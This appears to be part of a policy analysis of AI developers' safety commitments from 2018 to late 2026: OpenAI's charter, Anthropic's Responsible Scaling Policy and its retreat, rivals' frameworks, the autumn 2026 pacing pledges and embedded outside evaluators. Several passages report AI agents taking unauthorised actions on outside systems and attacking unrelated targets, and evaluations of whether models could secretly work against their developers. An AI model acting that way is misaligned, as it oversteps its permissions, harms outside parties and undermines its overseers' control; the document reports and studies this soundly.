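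Researchers could test commitment by running three slightly different versions of the same race. In one, a player could make a binding public promise to play safe throughout. In another, it could make a binding public promise to start safe and then match the rival's last move. In the third, nobody could promise anything. If rivals played unsafe more often against the unconditional promise than against no promise, they would be exploiting restraint, and if they did so less often, restraint would be spreading. Hiding each move for a few rounds would show how quickly a conditional promise loses its effect when players can't see each other's moves.

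## Company safety policies from 2018 to mid-2026: what rivals copied and what was weakened

AI developers have published promises of restraint since 2018, so rivals have had years to respond. If one company's restraint leads others to hold back, later policies should share the parts of earlier ones that require sacrifices from the company, as well as their format.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

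In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it was worried about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

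Some race models support promises like OpenAI's. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if a trailing team binds itself to full precautions, the leader no longer has a reason to skimp on its own. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects were value-aligned and how close they were to success, so no rival could count on its help.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the clause and its cap on shareholders' returns as ways of keeping its incentives in line with a good outcome. In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside as the clause had promised. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had written that month that the answer to AGI's "ring of power" was to share the technology broadly so that nobody held the ring. Anthropic has since made promises about its competitors too, but it has not promised to assist them.

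### How an if-then policy works

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In such a policy, a developer publishes rules for when it must add safeguards or halt, based on what its models can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea earlier that year.

One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If it could, Anthropic had to apply a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include programs called classifiers that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic could release a model with ordinary safeguards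 if it was clearly below the threshold, but had to hold back a model above it until ASL-3 was ready.

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold or only come close, and in such cases it added the safeguards as a precaution (Anthropic, 2026). It says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers and that the burden of complying was manageable. By the company's account, then, the policy changed what it did, at least when complying was fairly easy.

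In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that weapons risk came mainly from many users getting around the safeguards. Two months earlier it had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the level below.

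### How far the policies spread

The first joint promises came shortly before Anthropic's policy. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights and report publicly on safety. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. None of the commitments was to slow down or stop AI development.

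OpenAI followed Anthropic in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. That month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later.

By December 2025, twelve of those twenty companies had done so, including Meta and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not, such as Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

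METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve.

| Element | Policies with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
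| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Some of the copying was open. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledged in a footnote that the company's new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, which had appeared six months earlier. Another footnote credited Meta with helping to inspire OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track. According to Anthropic, some companies also built classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons.

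In its 2025 revision, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It argued that persuasion didn't meet the new criteria for severe harm, and moved that risk to its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

### Promises to halt

Eight of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting development, so the duty to stop was among the commitments rivals copied, but its strength varies a great deal. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. xAI's policy has conditions for halting deployment but not development, and xAI says it "may utilize" the policy's thresholds and procedures.

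OpenAI's rule is one of the firmest. If a model reaches a "Critical" level, for instance by enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new biological threat, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. However, OpenAI also expected to revise the framework before any model got that far. (In August 2026 it did slow some training because a model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).)

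Google weakened its wording over time. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols such as more precise tests. In the second version, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote only that its response "may involve" a hold. The third version (Google DeepMind, 2025) omits that sentence from its section on response plans and requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment, but not before further development.

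METR still counts Google among the eight, probably because Google requires adequate security for a model's weights before developing it further. But Google may judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, so a halt seems unlikely unless Google's security is worse than its competitors'.

### Clauses about less careful rivals

An adjustment clause lets a company relax its own rules if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, traces how Anthropic's clause changed. The original version, from 2023, was very narrow and let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's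 thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, writing in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It reasoned that such a release could raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, which would limit how much its own safeguards could help. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the danger had changed and judge that relaxing its rules would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer.

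The last condition requires little. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 40%. OpenAI could then relax its safeguards until they blocked 45%, provided it judged that most people with bad intentions would use the rival's model anyway. A second company with the same clause could do likewise, so the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for both companies.

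Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post, criticizes the framework more broadly. It says the new version is clearer than the old one but "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

Google has no separate adjustment clause in the main part of its framework, but its test of acceptable risk works much the same way. In the third version, Google reasons that if similar models from other companies have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this reasoning for misuse.

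These clauses are conditional commitments that protect careful companies against exploitation, but they probably do little to deter careless rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a firm holds back because its rival would otherwise race and cut into its profits. A developer that has already released a model without safeguards loses much less when OpenAI relaxes its own safeguards, perhaps only the advantage of a less restricted product. Any capable developer can also trigger the clause, including one that never intended to cooperate.

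### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed that language from the third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released on 24 February 2026. It divided its old promises into plans it would carry out whatever others did and recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

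Anthropic gave several reasons. Test results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments that a threshold had been crossed. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available before they finished. Governments had meanwhile turned their attention to growth and competitiveness. Finally, some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

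The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding or declaring that a threshold had been crossed. Williams and Freund explain that such a declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it called "not hard commitments", and to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. An appendix sets out how it will respond to competitors. The appendix currently defines "highly capable" as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

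| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads in highly capable models | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as the lead lasts |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
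| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is missing from Anthropic's appendix but follows from the other three. It describes the situation in which a company would lose the most by promising to pause and rivals would have the most reason to doubt that promise.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others were careless, but now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. If several companies adopt the new rule, they could all be careful or all be careless, as in a stag hunt, and each would be keeping its word. If each waits for "strong evidence" that the others are already careful, they may never start. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

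### The case for dropping the promise and the case against

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that pausing while others carried on would increase total risk, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This resembles the earlier hypothetical market, in which human approval raised the average error rate because customers moved to a less careful company.

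In Gan's model of three labs, by contrast, the risk of catastrophe falls when one lab almost stops, even though the others keep going. But Gan's labs are all equally dangerous, while Anthropic's argument depends on its being more careful than whoever would take its place. It is hard to work out how much more careful Anthropic would have to be, and any company has an interest in believing that it is more careful than its rivals.

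Critics respond that a promise dropped when it is about to bind was never a commitment. They have a point by Schelling's standard, because Anthropic's board could change the policy and the main penalty for doing so was damage to the company's reputation. The adjustment clause had also made the promise conditional in principle. But many people believed it was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. Some of those people now trust Anthropic's other promises less.

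The timing gives the critics some support. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the old policy required the company to develop a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic (2026) records the company's decision on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but adds that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. However, Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models without waiting for the threshold, and it wrote that the race it feared had "not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise to pause before having to keep it, because it expected that keeping it would mean giving up too much. Rivals may trust the next such promise little more than if Anthropic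 had broken this one.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it as the best of three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which they had already thought unlikely and which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the adjustment clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. The third option, which it chose, was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks.

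They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have pushed others to act. A report concluding that the risk is too high, but that the company will release the model anyway, is unlikely to have the same effect. They also argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

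In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this gives rivals no assurance that it will.

### Did companies do what they promised?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked sixteen companies against the eight commitments from 2023. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point on a question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked.

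The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The average for security of model weights was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, so the other five averaged a little over half.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than they did. Most of the commitments didn't require disclosure, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. Some companies hardly develop models, so a promise to protect model weights meant little for them. The scores also don't measure whether a company changed its behaviour because of its promise. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since nobody set up a way to monitor them, and recommend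 that companies publish evidence that outsiders can check.

Companies have mostly judged their own compliance with their safety policies. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had designed the tests in one area without the required safety margin. It considered the added risk minimal in every case. It also changed the policy to extend the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic was open about these failures, but rivals would also learn from the report that it could miss its own deadline and then extend it.

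### Why copying is weak evidence of reciprocation

The spread of safety policies fits Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards, but rivals may have had reasons other than reciprocation for adopting them. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, although Google took eight months.

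Governments were pressing all these companies at the same time. Google published its first framework in the month of the Seoul summit, and the other nine companies published theirs later. The companies also drew on the same people and ideas. METR had proposed such policies before any company adopted one, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. More recently, companies have written policies to satisfy new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit those laws, and Anthropic has a similar document.

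Publishing a policy is also much easier than delaying a model. When Anthropic reviewed what its policy had achieved, it listed other companies' frameworks and classifiers, and laws that now require companies to publish such frameworks. It didn't mention any rival that had delayed a model because Anthropic had.

Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 was a small test of whether companies also copy weakened commitments. Williams and Freund worried that others would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Google was the first of the two main rivals to revise its safety framework after that, in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI researcher, judges the revision an improvement. Google added thresholds for risks that are significant but not yet severe, and raised its security standard for models that could enable severe misuse. It did not adopt Anthropic's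 new risk reports, and it does not seem to have copied the retreat either, though two months is a short time to rewrite a policy.

Anthropic's safety policy may have had more influence through governments than through rivals choosing to copy it. It and similar policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the EU that now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, whether or not their competitors hold back.

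## The pledges of autumn 2026 to slow down and admit outside evaluators

Company safety policies spread over several years, so many things could explain why one company's policy came to resemble another's. The events of autumn 2026 took place over a much shorter period, which makes cause and effect easier to trace. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a promise that didn't depend on what rivals did. The heads of three rival companies answered within nine hours, and outsiders can compare their answers with what their companies had done by early December. This is the closest thing yet to a test of a unilateral commitment in AI, though other events in the same weeks could also have influenced the companies.

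### Before the pledges

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. They warned that progress might speed up beyond anyone's ability to control it and that the world might need "the option to buy time". But they wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

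Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Anthropic also endorsed it as a company, as the blogger Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories didn't promise to do anything themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI added the comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

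OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work that summer after their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on outside computer systems. OpenAI slowed some training in August. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, becoming the second of the leading companies to reveal such a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), both companies were also slowing some releases or giving new models to selected partners first, "but neither is stopping". These pauses came before the September pledges and followed each company's own incidents, so they can't count as responses to Anthropic's promise.

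### One promise and two proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the most serious of the summer's incidents, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

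He used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they would halt training. His plan had three steps.

| Step | Who has to act | What Anthropic promised to do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Give embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's | Each leading AI company | All of it, starting now |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democracies, with government support | Nothing |
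| Coordinate with authoritarian states | Governments | Nothing |

Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was therefore to allow inspection. It could have kept this commitment in full without slowing development. Amodei left the slowdown to later agreements, some of which he said would be legally difficult without the government's help.

Beginning with inspection makes sense because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a conditional slowdown can fail if a firm can speed up for long enough before its rival notices. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. But an evaluator can confirm that a company is keeping to a limit only if the company has accepted one.

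### The replies on 12 September

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the replies in order. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Musk heads SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

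Altman went further than the other two by also pledging that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

David Sacks, an investor and former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the pledges were either a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". He also argued, as others did, that a slowdown would let foreign adversaries catch up.

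Sacks's test was fair, because agreeing with an essay requires almost no sacrifice. Such statements should change nothing if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but they could help a little if it is a stag hunt. Musk's reply was probably the most informative, since he had previously declined to join in.

### Evaluators at Anthropic

Within a week, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, which would test models and their safeguards from inside the company (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up this kind of work. There were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic was paying its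 own evaluator and admitted that this was worse than pooled or government funding.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and talking to several other organisations. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive details.

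Those terms may have been hard to negotiate. Two days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October. The report, summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), relied on two people who knew about the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to ban evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

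In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both said that evaluators should be free to publish their main findings. Anthropic told Reuters that its established evaluators decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports and usually only removed secret details.

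### What OpenAI delivered

The government became involved before OpenAI signed up its own evaluators. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The deadline for having auditors is 31 December. A company that let evaluators in after the accord could have been following Anthropic's example, keeping its pledge to the White House, or both.

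OpenAI reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo Research is to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire is to study what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

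OpenAI says it gives these assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. This differs from Anthropic's approach, as the agreements with METR and Apollo show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
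| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, data, records and researchers |
| Can the company remove confidential details? | Yes | Yes, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Can the evaluator say that details are missing? | Yes | Yes, and explain how that affects its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

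OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and presents them as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, and he welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to admit them without being forced to. But he argues that access chosen for each assessment falls short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention that pledge, which he takes as a sign that the company may be backing away from it, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

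This is the best evidence of reciprocation so far, though it is mixed. Altman's pledge came on the same day as Amodei's and copied an unusual detail, the employee-like access, so a common cause such as the summer's incidents can't easily explain it. But OpenAI has yet to deliver that access. Its other steps are close to what the accord calls for, and it might have taken them without Anthropic's example. That example may also have influenced the accord, in which case it affected OpenAI through the government.

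Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced comparable agreements by early December. Neither Musk nor Hassabis promised in his reply to admit evaluators, so neither has broken such a promise. Signatories of the accord have until the end of December.

### What inspection revealed at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published two reports on Anthropic from an investigation that began in August, before Amodei's pledge. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If that share is right, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models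 about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also be weak evidence of progress on messier work.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the investigation's report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

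In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same report, which put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

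In the first week of November, Anthropic still stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Five days after METR's reports, it amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's findings may have prompted the change, though Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway. Either way, outsiders had checked a company's account of its own speed and publicly disagreed with it, which no earlier safety policy had achieved.

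According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, in cuts "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, but the cuts mean that rivals have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of that evidence.

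The conclusion may not slow a race either. A rival that reads that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before has some reason to hurry, especially in a highly decisive race, where Emery-Xu and colleagues found openness dangerous. So inspection can support a slowdown that companies have agreed on, but without an agreement it may convince them that they need to speed up.

### Anthropic delays its next model

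On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were to better protect the models' weights and improve alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay.

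*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists the other steps. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve, which has already delayed some launches. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several of its most senior leaders in capability research. It also won't use any model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it.

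Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, the delay could use up as much as half its lead. The actual loss is smaller because smaller-scale research continues. Amodei wrote in a footnote that this research would "make up some (but far from all) of the delay", according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

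The delay also looks smaller next to METR's estimate. If Anthropic were progressing at twice its old rate and all progress stopped for six weeks, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far over a full year as it used to (2 × 46/52).

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be so serious that somebody would blow the whistle. Evaluators with employee-like access should be able to settle the question by comparing what Anthropic had planned to train in November with what its computers did.

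If Amodei is right that the companies are only months apart, Anthropic may have done more than its February policy required, since the policy contains no promise to delay in a close race with a careless competitor. But the delay was voluntary, and rivals can't infer from it that Anthropic will delay again.

### A speed limit in law and in practice

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a federal law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Government agencies could block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards hadn't kept up with their capabilities.

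Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter. If a company trained a new frontier model every 60 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of capability research for almost a quarter of its time as the newest, and a 60-day wait would keep it out for all of that time. Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait. The wait would matter more if AI sped up its own development. If each model had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four.

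Anthropic treats the 14 days as an experiment and may lengthen the wait. Comparing the 14 days with the 60 gives a rough idea of how much restraint the company will accept alone and how much it wants only if a law binds everyone. This fits the problem described in the July statement. Sacks had challenged this position in September, but by December Anthropic had moved partway towards meeting his test.

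Amodei expects unilateral steps to spread through the "race to the top", in which companies compete mainly for staff and sometimes for customers or good publicity. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice brought them to Anthropic, and writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He adds that a leading company has the most influence but also speeds up the whole field by leading.

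This conflicts with the race models in which the favourite loses most by holding back and the underdog speeds up in response. Those models leave out recruitment and reputation. But Amodei's examples concern practices a company can adopt without falling behind, and a rival that wants to impress recruits can invite evaluators without delaying a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its care. He argues that competing on both is not worth it if the standard of care at the top is still far too low.

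### Did anyone else slow down?

METR's estimate can't show whether the September pledges slowed anyone. It compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, so much of the acceleration it measures came before Amodei's essay. The investigation also ended before Anthropic announced its delay. The estimate does show that Anthropic was progressing unusually fast as autumn began, so the company could slow down considerably and still progress faster than it did in 2025.

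Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its overall progress. According to the news site Decrypt, the company found that an internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A steady rate isn't restraint, and the company didn't present it as a response to the pledges. Then, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap, as Constantin notes. That seems closer to advertising speed than to slowing down.

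Companies also kept introducing models. Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 in late September and introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. By then, outside testers were using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Without the companies' launch plans from before September, outsiders can't tell whether the pledges delayed these models.

Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted whether anyone could release them safely. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. A company that withholds its best model but uses it to build the next one may still be racing in a way that rivals can't see.

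A commenter on LessWrong wrote, without giving a source, that safety problems had slowed OpenAI this autumn by about as much as Anthropic's delay. Even if that is true, OpenAI would have slowed because of its own problems, not because a rival did. There is therefore much better evidence that rivals reciprocate on inspection than on pace. OpenAI answered Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators with a similar offer and a partial version of it, but no rival is known to have postponed a training run because Anthropic held back.

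### Incidents, elections, share sales and threatened laws

The summer's incidents probably explain much of what happened. They gave OpenAI and Anthropic reasons to slow some training before either made a pledge, and Amodei cited the most serious incident as a main reason for his essay. They explain the November delay less well, since Amodei wrote that it wasn't a response to any incident. Still, a company that has recently had such problems is likely to be more cautious for a while.

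The pledges appeared 51 days before the November midterm elections, and Berkowitz reported that legislators had begun to think that cracking down on AI would win votes. In the weeks after the election, OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators and Anthropic announced its delay. Both steps are small compared with what the companies spend on development, but they are evidence against Sacks's suspicion that the pledges were only an election-season performance, because in that case the companies should have lost interest after polling day.

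The threat of new laws could still explain the pledges after the election. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause, and Berkowitz thought that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that by the end of November, power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were growing. Another reader on LessWrong noticed that Anthropic's delay would end at about the time the new Congress took its seats. But Amodei also asks for a law that lets agencies block his company's models and leaves states free to go further, which a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do.

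Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader can benefit if everyone slows down, because that may preserve its lead. This could explain the September proposals, but it less easily explains a delay that Anthropic imposed on itself alone. News of the delay came less than two weeks after the shares began trading, too late to help sell them, though a sceptic could answer that this was a convenient time to announce something investors might dislike. OpenAI postponed its own listing, and Altman said that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better in private.

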